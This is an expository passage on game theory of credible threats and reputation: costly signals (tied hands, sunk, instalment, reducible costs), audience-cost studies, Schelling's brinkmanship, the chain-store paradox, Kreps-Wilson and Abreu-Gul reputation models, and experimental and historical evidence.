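A larger demand can also make the other side more willing to stand firm. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, assumes that conceding is more painful the more one concedes. Say that two people are again dividing 100, that deadlock is worth 0, and that each unit a person concedes from their demand takes an extra 1 off their payoff. Bea has demanded 60. If Al demands 60 and stands firm, Bea can give up 20 of her demand and accept the remaining 40. Her payoff would be 40 minus 20, or 20, so she concedes. If Al demands 75, she would have to give up 35 to accept the remaining 25. Her payoff would be −10, so she prefers deadlock.

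In Dutta's model, neither bargainer concedes in equilibrium. Both foresee who would give way, so they make compatible demands from the start, unless they hold out for a while with demands that neither will drop. A higher cost of conceding increases a bargainer's share, although it looks like a weakness.

Negotiations can also break down when nobody has a commitment device. Crawford's slides review experiments by Alvin Roth and his colleagues in which pairs of people had to agree by a deadline on how to share 100 lottery tickets, or both got nothing. Between 8 and 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the experiment and what the participants knew. Failures were especially common when participants knew enough to appeal to two different ideas of a fair split, such as equal tickets and equal expected winnings. A deadlock is therefore weak evidence that either side had committed itself.

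### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments seldom have a court that would enforce a bet between them. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two other ways leaders can support a threat. They can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. The usual example is an *audience cost*, which observers, such as voters, impose on a threatener who backs down. Leaders can also *sink costs* by spending something upfront that they cannot recover, as when they mobilise troops.

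A tied-hands cost changes the threatener's incentives, as the forfeit in the contract does. If a leader would lose more than 20 in public standing by backing down, the target should comply even if it is sure the leader never wanted to fight.

Money already spent does not change the threatener's choice after a refusal. If the threatener has spent 25, it ends up with −45 by carrying out the threat and −25 by backing down. Carrying out the threat is still worse by 20, so a reluctant threatener backs down. The spending can matter only by changing what the target infers about the threatener's type.

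What the target can infer from spending depends on which threateners would spend that much. The willing threateners in the previous section gain 5 by carrying out the threat. If spending were enough to persuade the target, reluctant threateners would spend up to 30 to get what they demand. Willing ones would spend at most 25, because they can get 5 even if the target refuses, so no amount of spending could identify them. But if willing threateners valued what they demand at 60, they would spend up to 55, and a sum between 30 and 55 would distinguish them from reluctant ones. This assumption is closer to Fearon's model, in which leaders differ in how much they value what is in dispute.

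Fearon found that in equilibrium leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. In the bluffing equilibrium described earlier, the penalty for backing down was fixed at 10, which was too small to make any leader carry out the threat. Leaders who can choose the size of their signal, however, have no reason to send a small one, because it would suggest they lack the resolve for a larger one.

He also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands makes war more likely. Suppose one target in ten always refuses, because it would lose more by complying than from the harm. A reluctant threatener that has tied its hands gains 30 from each of the other nine and loses 20 on the tenth, an average gain of 25. It loses nothing when the target complies, but in one encounter out of ten it carries out a threat that it would otherwise have backed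 down from.

### Costs paid later and costs that can be recovered

Fearon's two signals differ in when the threatener bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these two distinctions yield four combinations. The threatener bears *instalment costs* later, whatever it does, as with the cost of running a military base abroad. It bears *reducible costs* up front but can recover or offset them by carrying out the threat. The table applies a cost of 25 to the worked example.

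| Type of cost | Target complies | Target refuses, threatener executes | Target refuses, threatener backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | −20 | 0 |
| Tied hands | +30 | −20 | −25 |
| Sunk | +5 | −45 | −25 |
| Instalment, if certain to be paid | +5 | −45 | −25 |
| Reducible, with full recovery | +5 | −20 | −25 |

After a refusal, a fully reducible cost has the same effect as tied hands, because the threatener loses the 25 only if it backs down. But if the target complies, a threatener that tied its hands keeps the whole 30, while one with a reducible cost cannot recover its 25.

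Instalments would be equivalent to sunk costs if payment were certain, but a government can often stop paying. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, and roughly estimates that maintaining it would cost $260 million a year. An adversary that expects the base to close in two years will not be swayed by what it would cost over twenty years. Instalments may therefore need to be backed by tied hands.

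Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy blockaded the island and evacuated families from the American base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Evacuations and hospital beds make fighting less costly without helping to win battles, so Quek classes them as reducible costs. The hospital report reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. But he also learned that American forces were on high alert and that an invasion might be imminent, so we can't tell from this case how much the hospital report mattered.

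Quek then tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. X's signal had one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

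| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs made the threat more believable than no cost did. The difference for high instalment costs was small enough to be due to chance. A low cost helped only if it was reducible, and the other three types of low cost produced slightly lower believability ratings than no cost. These drops were also small enough to be due to chance, but they fit Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve.

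Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the wording of the scenarios evidently affected people's answers. The threats in the first column all cost nothing, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, perhaps because some versions drew more attention to what X would do next. Respondents also had nothing at stake. Nobody told them how much a war would cost X, so they could not tell whether a penalty of 10 was enough to make X fight.

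Quek's sunk-cost result goes beyond what the worked example would predict for a threatener that only loses money. It also differs from the results of his earlier experiments, in which people played a signalling game with real payoffs. Participants with a strong interest in fighting were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers gave in equally often with or without the signal. People may agree in a survey that a costly threat is more believable but not act on that belief.

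Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to governments' promises about AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives continued accounting for the chips in data centres as an example of an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable AI models as an example of a reducible cost. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. A tied-hands penalty would have to exceed what even an aggressive government with that lead could gain by breaking its word. A penalty of 25 is enough when the gain is 20, but not if the gain later grows to 200. Signals of present intentions may also become unreliable when the people in government change. The paper therefore also considers measures that would make an attack on rivals difficult or impossible, rather than only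 penalising it.

### Do audiences punish empty threats?

Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who expect to face them will avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Michael Tomz addressed this problem with a survey experiment in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He told American adults about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to use force but did nothing when the invasion continued. In both, the invader succeeded and American troops never fought. About 49 per cent of respondents disapproved of the president when he made the empty threat, compared with 33 per cent when he stayed out.

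The difference of 16 percentage points shows that some people mind the broken threat itself. It doesn't show whether a leader would fight a war to avoid that loss of approval, as a leader with a penalty above 20 would in the worked example.

Audience costs help the threatener only if foreign observers also expect them. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo showed members of the American public pairs of countries in a dispute and asked which country was more likely to stand firm. They varied many of the countries' characteristics at random to separate the influence of each one. Respondents paid attention to military capabilities, the stakes, costly signals and past actions. A study of elite decision-makers found that they interpreted costly signals in much the same way. The next section discusses the value of past actions as evidence.

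But both groups thought democracies less resolved than autocracies. This fits poorly with a claim in Fearon's 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He argued that audience costs mount as a public crisis goes on, and that democratic leaders can use them more effectively because they answer to voters. If observers assume that voters will restrain a leader from fighting, answering to voters may weaken a threat.

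Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them (*The Cost of Empty Threats*, 2011). Leaders usually avoided threats that would clearly commit them, to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. When the public wanted its country to stand firm, it would have blamed a leader for giving way even if he had never made a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to think about democratic threats in the way the theory requires. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also studied a dozen crises between great powers and, in a passage that Quek quotes, writes that it is hard to find a case where audience costs played much of a role.

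The experiments and the histories can both be right. Tomz gave his respondents an unmistakable threat, and such threats seem to be rare in practice. Leaders may avoid them because they fear the penalty for backing down. That would explain why historians see few leaders punished, but it would not support the idea that leaders often use audience costs to win disputes. To use them that way, leaders would have to create the penalty on purpose, and their opponents would have to notice it.

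### Threats that leave something to chance

Some harms are so costly to the threatener that committing to them is dangerous even if the commitment works. Suppose that execution would cost the threatener in the worked example 200 instead of 20, as a nuclear power might lose more than its victim. If the target yields with probability y, a threatener committed to certain execution expects

30y − 200(1 − y).

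This is positive only if y is above 200/230, or about 0.87. The target may fail to yield for many reasons, such as not understanding the threat, losing control of its own agents, or having different payoffs from what the threatener thinks.

Schelling proposed a smaller threat, which he made by attaching a probability to the large one. Suppose that a refusal triggers a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of execution. That is above the target's critical risk of 0.3, so the target should still comply. But a refusal now costs the threatener only 0.35 × 200 = 70 on average. It expects

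30y − 70(1 − y),

which is positive if y is above 0.70. If the target yields 80 per cent of the time, the certain threat loses the threatener 16 on average, while the 35 per cent threat gains it 10.

This comparison assumes that both threats are equally likely to succeed, which Schelling recognised as a special case. The assumption is reasonable if threats fail mainly because the message gets lost. But if targets differ in their critical risk, a greater risk will make more of them comply, and the threatener must weigh the extra compliance against the extra danger. In the example, a threat certain to be carried out would have to raise the chance of compliance from 80 per cent to above 91 per cent to match the threatener's expected gain of 10.

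Threatening a lower risk also makes accidents less likely. A driver whose passenger pulls a gun might accelerate to a dangerous speed and refuse to slow down until the passenger throws the gun out of the window. They could crash before the passenger has time to obey. Suppose a target that complies still faces one tenth of the threatened risk. With the 35 per cent threat, the chance of disaster despite compliance is 3.5 per cent. In the terms used earlier for assurance, p is 0.35 and r is 0.035, and the difference of 0.315 is just enough to make the target comply. The threatener expects 0.965 × 30 − 0.035 × 200, or about 22, from a target that complies. It would expect only 7 if it threatened certain disaster with the same defect.

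The idea suits compellence especially well, because a threatener often has to start the harm to show it is serious. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that has a fixed chance each day of starting a nuclear war. The threatener sets it going, cannot stop it early, and tells the target that it will run until the target complies. Starting a war outright would be pointless, but a small daily risk gives the target time to give in and a reason to hurry. If the target holds out for a month and nothing happens, it still has no reason to think the box is harmless, because the chance of war each day stays the same.

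No government has such a box, but Schelling thought that limited wars and crises work in a similar way. Troops on alert may misread a radar signal, commanders may exceed their orders, and each side may misjudge how far the other has committed itself. Fighting a small war therefore exposes both sides to some risk of a large one. He defined *brinkmanship* as deliberately creating such a risk. He described the brink as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, so a person who steps onto it may fall without deciding to jump.

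### Why the risk must itself be credible

A lottery alone does not make a threat credible. Suppose the threatener decides whether to start the lottery only after the target has refused. The threatener would lose 70 on average by starting it and would gain nothing, so the threatener would not start it. The target could ignore this threat even more confidently than the original one, because the threatener would have lost only 20 by carrying that one out.

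Schelling insisted that one cannot raise the risk "just by saying so". A leader who says he may or may not retaliate is still free to choose, and the target can guess what he would prefer when the time comes. The uncertainty has to come from something he does not fully control. Someone in a rowing boat who says "Row, or I'll tip us both into the water" is easy to disbelieve. If he starts rocking the boat, the other person can see that it might tip over even if he doesn't want it to.

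He might still rock the boat after a refusal, because the other person could still give in. The political scientist Robert Powell built this idea into formal models of brinkmanship, including those in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). Two states take turns to give way or to raise the risk that events will get out of control. At each turn, a state decides whether winning the dispute is worth a little more risk, and neither state ever chooses to start a nuclear war.

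The worked example shows why small steps can be credible when a large one is not. Suppose that the threatener can create a 2 per cent risk of disaster and that the target, if they both survive, then gives in with probability z. The step is worth

0.98 × 30 × z − 0.02 × 200,

which is positive when z is above about 0.14. A single step of 35 per cent would not be worth taking even if the target were certain to give in afterwards, because the threatener would expect to lose 70 and gain 19.5. The most it would risk for a certain surrender is 30/230, or 13 per cent.

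Powell defines a state's *resolve* as the greatest risk it will run rather than give way. Here the target would accept a risk of up to 30 per cent to avoid complying, while the threatener would accept only 13 per cent to get its way. If both know this, the target can outlast the threatener, so the threatener should not start. In Powell's models with complete information, the side with less resolve gives way or never makes a challenge, and no dangerous crisis occurs. The earlier comparison showed that a threat carrying a 35 per cent risk is worth making if something binds the threatener to it, but a threatener that can stop at any time cannot reach that level of risk.

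Crises arise when each side is unsure of the other's resolve. Suppose some threateners would lose only 50 in a disaster. They would accept a risk of up to 30/80, or 37.5 per cent, which is more than the target would accept. A threatener that would lose 200 can take the first small step, hoping the target will mistake it for one that would lose only 50. If the target gives in at once, the less resolved side has won. If the target resists, both sides have already risked disaster, and the threatener has to decide whether another step would persuade the target or only add to the danger.

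In a later article, *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell described how bringing more military force into a dispute improves a state's chance of winning it but also makes escalation more likely. A state that could win locally with little danger can leave its opponent to decide whether avoiding a loss is worth raising a risk that neither side fully controls.

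## When does a record of past behaviour make a threat credible?

A threatener that will meet other targets later may have a reason to carry out a threat at a loss. In the worked example, execution costs 20, but if the punishment persuades one later target to pay 30, the threatener gains overall. Such a threat can be credible without a contract or lottery, as long as later targets know what the threatener did. In the 1970s, however, Selten found that this reasoning fails if everybody knows which target will be last.

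### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, imagined a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns. In every town, one local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns.

| What happens in one town | Competitor's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
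| The competitor enters and the store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The store would share the market if there were only one town. With 20 towns, fighting the first few competitors seems sensible, because a price war costs the store 2 compared with sharing, while each later competitor it scares away is worth 3.

Backward induction gives a different answer. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The last competitor can work this out and enters, whatever happened in the other 19 towns. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot deter the last competitor, so the store shares the market there too, and the nineteenth competitor enters. The same argument applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter and the store never fights.

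Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how extreme this conclusion is. Even if the store has fought every previous competitor, the next one should still expect it to share the market, because the store's past behaviour does not affect what it will do next. In an earlier working paper, Selten (1974) called the disagreement between game theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing". He thought that explaining what people actually do would require a theory of limited rationality.

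The argument works only if there is a last town to start from. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the series of competitors is endless, the store can credibly threaten to fight all of them. But an endless series also has many other equilibria, so it does not explain why a reputation for fighting would arise.

### A small chance that the incumbent likes to fight

Selten's argument also requires every player to be certain of the store's payoffs, and certain that every other player is too. Rosenthal was the first to attack this assumption. He thought players should assign a probability to every possible later move, as in an ordinary decision under uncertainty, instead of treating the backward-induction move as certain.

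*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models the objection. An incumbent firm faces a known number of possible entrants, one at a time. Nearly all incumbents are reluctant in the sense used earlier. They lose 1 if they fight an entrant, get 0 if they share the market, and get more than 1 if the entrant stays out. A few are willing to fight, because their costs are unusual or they enjoy it. The incumbent knows its own type, but the entrants know only how common each type is.

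If a reluctant incumbent shares one market, it reveals that it is reluctant. Selten's argument then applies to the rest of the game, so all later entrants come in. If it fights, the next entrant still cannot rule out that it is willing to fight. While enough entrants remain, a reluctant incumbent therefore does better by imitating a willing one, and the entrants stay out because they expect any incumbent to fight.

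Milgrom and Roberts reached the same result by assuming a different doubt among entrants. In their main model, a profit-maximising incumbent always loses by fighting, but the entrants suspect that it might be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Even as this suspicion shrinks towards zero, the chance that an entrant stays out for fear of a fight does not, though the chance of a price war does.

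Milgrom and Roberts mention several industries where firms may have fought a new rival to deter later entry. Government studies in the early twentieth century described shipping companies that sent "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, Maxwell House fought it in fierce price wars, which may have been a main reason Procter & Gamble decided at the time not to enter the New York City market. Milgrom and Roberts concede that it is hard to tell whether the shipping companies meant to frighten later entrants or only to beat the rival in front of them.

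### How many entrants are enough?

Suppose that an entrant gains 0.5 if the incumbent shares the market and loses 0.5 if it fights. The entrant then stays out if it thinks a fight is more than 50 per cent likely. Let p be the probability that the incumbent is willing, as the entrants see it. Willing incumbents always fight, so Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

probability that the incumbent is willing, after a fight = p / (overall chance of a fight).

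The threshold for p follows by working backwards.

1. The last entrant expects a fight only from a willing incumbent, so it stays out if p is above 0.5.
2. With two entrants left, a reluctant incumbent fights only to impress the last one, which requires raising p to 0.5. If p starts lower than that, reluctant incumbents fight just often enough for a fight to bring it to exactly 0.5. By the formula, the overall chance of a fight is then p / 0.5. The entrant stays out if this is above 0.5, which means that p is above 0.25.
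3. With three entrants left, a fight has to raise p to 0.25. The chance of a fight is p / 0.25, and the entrant stays out if p is above 0.125.

Each additional entrant halves the threshold, so with n entrants left it is 0.5ⁿ. If 5 per cent of incumbents are willing, that share is below the threshold when four entrants remain (0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent) but above it when five remain (0.5⁵, or about 3.1 per cent). Entrants therefore stay out as long as five or more remain, however many there were at the start.

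If an entrant gains b when the incumbent shares the market and loses 1 − b when the incumbent fights, then b is the entrant's critical risk and the threshold becomes b to the power n. The table shows how many remaining entrants are needed for deterrence.

| Share of incumbents who are willing | Critical risk 0.3 | Critical risk 0.5 | Critical risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 5% | 3 | 5 | 29 |
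| 1% | 4 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 66 |

Making willing incumbents a hundred times rarer, from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, only triples the number of entrants needed. The critical risk affects that number much more. An incumbent that wants to keep entrants out of a very attractive market must face dozens of them before its reputation can protect it.

### What happens near the end

With the 5 per cent prior, the fifth entrant from the end still stays out, but the fourth comes in. From then on, reluctant incumbents sometimes fight and sometimes share. Each row below assumes that every earlier entrant, starting with the fourth from the end, has come in and that the incumbent has fought them all.

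| Entrants left | Probability that the incumbent is willing | Chance that a reluctant incumbent fights | Overall chance of a fight | What the entrant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 100% | 100% | Stays out |
| 5 | 5% | 79% | 80% | Stays out |
| 4 | 5% | 37% | 40% | Enters |
| 3 | 12.5% | 43% | 50% | Either |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% | Either |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | Either |

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 incumbents are willing to fight and the other 950 are reluctant. When four entrants are left and one comes in, all 50 willing incumbents fight, and so do 350 of the reluctant ones. The other 600 share the market and permanently lose their reputation. Willing incumbents now make up 12.5 per cent of the 400 that fought. If the next entrant comes in against all 400, the 50 willing incumbents and 150 of the reluctant ones fight. After one more entry, 50 of each remain, so the last entrant is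 equally likely to face a willing incumbent or a reluctant one.

The mixing has the same cause as in the bluffing equilibrium described earlier. A fight with four entrants left would not keep the next one out if every reluctant incumbent fought at that point, but it would keep out all the remaining entrants if none did.

The entrants' behaviour must also leave the reluctant incumbent indifferent between fighting and not fighting. The incumbent loses 1 by fighting. If it earns 2 whenever an entrant stays out, the next entrant must stay out half the time after a fight, so that the average gain of 1 offsets the loss.

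### What a record can prove

In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an incumbent that has fought nine entrants and shared the market with one has shown that it is reluctant to fight, so entrants no longer fear it. The negotiating program of Kraus and colleagues would instead average past behaviour, giving a threatener that had carried out nine threats out of ten a 90 per cent chance of carrying out the next.

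Fighting doesn't always improve the threatener's reputation either. When many entrants remain, every incumbent would fight, so a fight prevents the loss of a reputation but leaves p unchanged. A fight makes the entrants more afraid only near the end, when a reluctant incumbent might well give way. Entrants also learn nothing about an incumbent that nobody has challenged. A government that has kept the peace for forty years may have made believable threats, or it may have faced no one who wanted to attack.

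These conclusions depend on how entrants interpret surprising moves. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two entrants in which even an incumbent that is willing to fight shares the first market, because the second entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Every player's behaviour is rational given those beliefs. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by assuming that more fighting in the past never makes an incumbent look less willing to fight. That assumption seems reasonable for price wars, but less obviously so for a government that fights over a trivial insult, since observers could read the fight as a sign of insecurity.

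### The worked example with a second target

The same method applies to the worked example, where targets have a critical risk of 0.3. If one threatener in ten is willing and making a threat costs the threatener nothing, a single target refuses. With two targets in succession, the threshold for the first falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, just below the 0.1 probability that the threatener is willing, so the first target complies.

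Suppose the first target refused anyway. A reluctant threatener would carry out the threat with probability 7/27, or about 26 per cent. Including willing threateners, the overall chance that the threat is carried out is one in three, slightly more than the target is prepared to risk. If it were carried out, the second target would put the chance that the threatener is willing at 30 per cent and would be indifferent between complying and refusing. If the second target complied two-thirds of the time, the threatener would gain 30 × 2/3 = 20 on average, which exactly covers the cost of the punishment.

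The first target complies, however, so the second learns nothing. It still puts the chance of a willing threatener at 10 per cent and refuses. The reluctant threatener then backs down, having collected 30 from the first target and nothing from the second.

The threatener also has to care enough about the future. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the incumbent discounts each later encounter by a constant factor. With the payoffs of the worked example, a reluctant threatener gives up its reputation if it values each encounter at less than 40 per cent as much as the one before. Even payments of 30 from an endless series of future targets would then be worth less than 20 to it today. A government that expects to lose the next election may be in this position, unless its successor inherits the reputation and the government cares what happens after it leaves office.

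A threat may be credible even if every target knows that the threatener is reluctant to carry it out. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that, for the threat to fail, each target must also know that the others know. If the first target suspects that the second is still unsure, it will expect the threatener to punish a refusal in order to deter the second. Selten's argument requires common knowledge that the threatener is reluctant, which parties to a real dispute rarely have.

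### When both sides have a reputation to protect

Targets can build reputations too. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single entrant meets the same incumbent repeatedly, and the entrant may be a type that enters even when the incumbent is certain to fight. Neither side wants to be the first to show weakness, so in each round an ordinary entrant or incumbent has only a small chance of giving in. Both can lose money in a long price war even though each is almost certainly a type that would rather stop. Milgrom and Roberts thought the coffee war between Folger's and Maxwell House closely resembled this model.

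*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applies the idea to dividing a sum of money. Each side may be *inflexible*, which means that it demands a fixed share and accepts nothing less. Flexible bargainers can imitate inflexible ones. If the two demands add up to more than the whole sum, each side waits for the other to accept the share on offer. The implicit threat is to hold out forever, and its execution cost is the delay.

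Suppose Ana and Ben each demand 0.6 of the total and discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a year. Ben thinks Ana is inflexible with probability 0.1, and Ana thinks Ben is inflexible with probability 0.01. In Abreu and Gul's solution, Ben gives in immediately with probability 0.9.

**How fast each side gives in.** If Ana concedes, she gets the 0.4 that Ben's demand leaves her. Waiting a little longer delays that 0.4, which costs her 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a year. If Ben concedes in the meantime, she gets 0.6 instead, a gain of 0.2. A flexible Ana is willing to mix between waiting and conceding only if the two balance. Write λ for the rate at which Ben concedes, so that over a very short time his chance of conceding is λ times its length. Then

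0.2 × λ = 0.04, so λ = 0.2 a year.

The numbers are the same for Ben, so Ana also concedes at a rate of 0.2 per year. If neither side concedes at the start, the probability that each is still holding out after t years, ignoring what the other does, is e^(−0.2t).

Inflexible bargainers never concede, so the longer someone holds out, the more likely it is that they are inflexible. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ana is inflexible after she has held out for t years is 0.1 × e^(0.2t), which reaches 1 after about 11.5 years. Ben's probability is 0.01 × e^(0.2t), which takes about 23 years to reach 1.

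**Why Ben has to concede at the start.** The two probabilities must reach 1 at the same moment. If Ana's got there first, a flexible Ben would know that she would never give in and would concede at once. Just before that moment, Ana would stop conceding and wait for this windfall, so she would not be conceding at the steady rate that the equilibrium requires. Ben's probability therefore has to catch up with Ana's at the very beginning, by rising from 0.01 to 0.1. It rises only if he might have conceded and did not:

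0.01 / (probability that Ben does not concede at once) = 0.1.

The probability that Ben does not concede is therefore 0.1, so he concedes with probability 0.9, averaged over both types. An inflexible Ben never concedes, so a flexible Ben concedes with probability 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91.

Ben concedes at once in nine cases out of ten, and a flexible Ana then gets 0.6. Otherwise both wait, and she can expect 0.4, the same as she would get by conceding. On average she gets 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, while a flexible Ben gets 0.4. More than half of the disputes in which both wait end within two years, but some last more than a decade, and if both sides really are inflexible, they never agree.

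With equal demands and discount rates, the probability that Ben concedes immediately depends only on the ratio of the two priors. If Ana were inflexible with a probability of one in a thousand and Ben with one in ten thousand, he would still concede at once with probability 0.9. Ana would get nearly everything she asked for, even though neither would have much reason to think the other inflexible.

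### Why a larger demand can weaken a reputation

Ana can ask for too much. Suppose she demands 0.9 instead of 0.6, while the priors and Ben's demand of 0.6 stay the same. Her demand leaves Ben only 0.1, so he loses 0.01 for each year he waits to accept it, and he would gain 0.5 if she gave in. To keep him indifferent, she can concede at a rate of only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 a year. Ben's rate is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 a year.

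Because Ana would hardly ever concede even if she were flexible, Ben learns little about her when she holds out. Her probability of being inflexible would now take about 115 years to reach 1, and his about 58. Ana is now the one who must concede at the start, with probability 0.68, though she is still ten times as likely as Ben to be inflexible.

Patience helps for a related reason. An impatient opponent loses more by waiting, so a bargainer has to concede faster to keep that opponent willing to wait, and holding out becomes stronger evidence of inflexibility. Abreu and Gul also let each side choose among many demands, and show that as inflexible types become extremely rare, long delays disappear and the players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates. If Ben were twice as impatient as Ana, for example, she would get two-thirds.

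### What people do in the laboratory

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), people played the chain-store game for money-like stakes over eight periods, with a different entrant in each. Weak monopolists, whose best response in any single period was to share the market, often fought all the entrants in the early periods. They did so whether or not the experimenters had included some strong monopolists, who always did better by fighting.

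Monopolists fought even when none of them were strong, which contradicts Selten's solution but does not by itself support Kreps and Wilson's. Participants may have suspected that some of the others would enjoy a fight or misunderstand the game. With a critical risk of 0.5, the first of eight entrants should stay out if it thinks that more than 0.4 per cent of monopolists are like this. Because such a small suspicion is enough, Kreps and Wilson's theory can fit almost any early fighting if the analyst can assume the suspicion without measuring it.

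The theory did worse on the details. Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions. They also found important departures from sequential equilibrium in general. Kreps and Wilson use this solution, which requires every move to be optimal given beliefs that fit the players' strategies. People evidently see the value of deterring later entrants, but they don't adjust the odds of a fight as precisely as the equilibrium requires.

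Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) doubt that we can learn much about real markets from these results, because the experiment drastically reduced the players' choices. A real firm has to choose a price, and its rivals have to work out whether a low price is an attack or merely reflects low costs. Bruttel and Glöckner also describe a classroom experiment in which incumbents operated in several markets. The evidence on the incumbents' strategies was mixed, and they became monopolists only some of the time.

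Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in a series of experiments. They introduced bargainers who stuck to fixed demands, and many participants imitated them, as the model predicts. Others opened with demands low enough to be compatible with those fixed demands.

Participants also made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the model predicts. In Abreu and Gul's model, a long conflict is a sign that the two sides started with similar reputations or that one of them was inflexible. Some participants, however, may have held out because they were angry or overestimated how soon the other would give in. If so, a bargainer who treats every extra month of resistance as evidence of inflexibility would give in too readily to an opponent who is only optimistic.

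Embrey and colleagues conclude that the model is most useful when the reason for stubborn behaviour is well established. One example would be a union whose rules forbid its negotiators to accept less than a certain wage. It is harder to say how many heads of government are inflexible, or about what.

### Do governments judge each other by their past?

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press argues that leaders facing a threat pay little attention to whether the adversary kept its word in earlier disputes. They ask instead whether it has the power to carry out the threat at an acceptable cost, and whether it has enough at stake to want to. Governments often justify a costly fight by saying that their reputation depends on it, and Press argues that this is usually a mistake.

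Press studied what German leaders and their advisers said about Britain and France before the Second World War, what the British and Americans said about the Soviet Union over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and what the Americans said during the Cuban missile crisis. Berlin is his most useful case because the two explanations make opposite predictions about it. In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He set another in 1961 and dropped that too. If leaders judged threats by the record, his threats should have lost credibility, but Press finds that Western leaders took them more seriously as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew.

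Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). States that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges, even in circumstances unlike those of the earlier dispute. The finding comes from statistics on many military disputes between states, rather than a close study of a few crises.

The two studies look at different stages of a dispute. Press starts with crises, when somebody has already issued a challenge. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo ask which states get challenged in the first place, and a reputation may have most of its effect at that stage. In Kreps and Wilson's model, entrants stay away from a feared incumbent for most of the game, so a historian who studied only the price wars would miss nearly all the cases in which the reputation deterred entry.

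This can hide the effect of a record. Suppose, for example, that rivals use a state's record and its stakes to estimate how likely it is to fight, and challenge it only if they put the chance below 30 per cent.

| State's record | Stakes | Chance that it would fight | Do rivals challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood firm | High | 50% | No |
| Stood firm | Low | 25% | Yes |
| Backed down | High | 25% | Yes |
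| Backed down | Low | 5% | Yes |

A good record protects the state with high stakes from any challenge. In the two middle rows, one state stood firm in the past and the other backed down, yet both are equally likely to fight. Without its record, the first state would have had only a 5 per cent chance of fighting, but to a historian comparing these two rows, the record appears to make no difference.

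Statistical studies can mistake the effect of lasting weakness for the effect of a state's record. A state may have backed down ten years ago because it was weak, and rivals may challenge it today because it is still weak. Backing down would then be correlated with later challenges even if nobody remembered the first dispute. Researchers can control for the size of a state's army and economy, but they have no good measure of how much its government cares about a particular island or ally. Press's Berlin case avoids this problem because Soviet power was rising while the Soviet record got worse. The case shows that the growth of the Soviet arsenal outweighed any effect of the record, but it doesn't show that the record had no effect.

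The survey experiment by Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo described earlier avoids both problems. It assigned each country's record at random, so the record could not merely reflect weakness, and no rival had already filtered out the countries that looked too dangerous. The weight respondents gave to past actions is good evidence that people use a record when they are shown one. It is weaker evidence that a cabinet would look for one, since a cabinet has intelligence reports on the adversary's forces and can study the dispute for weeks.

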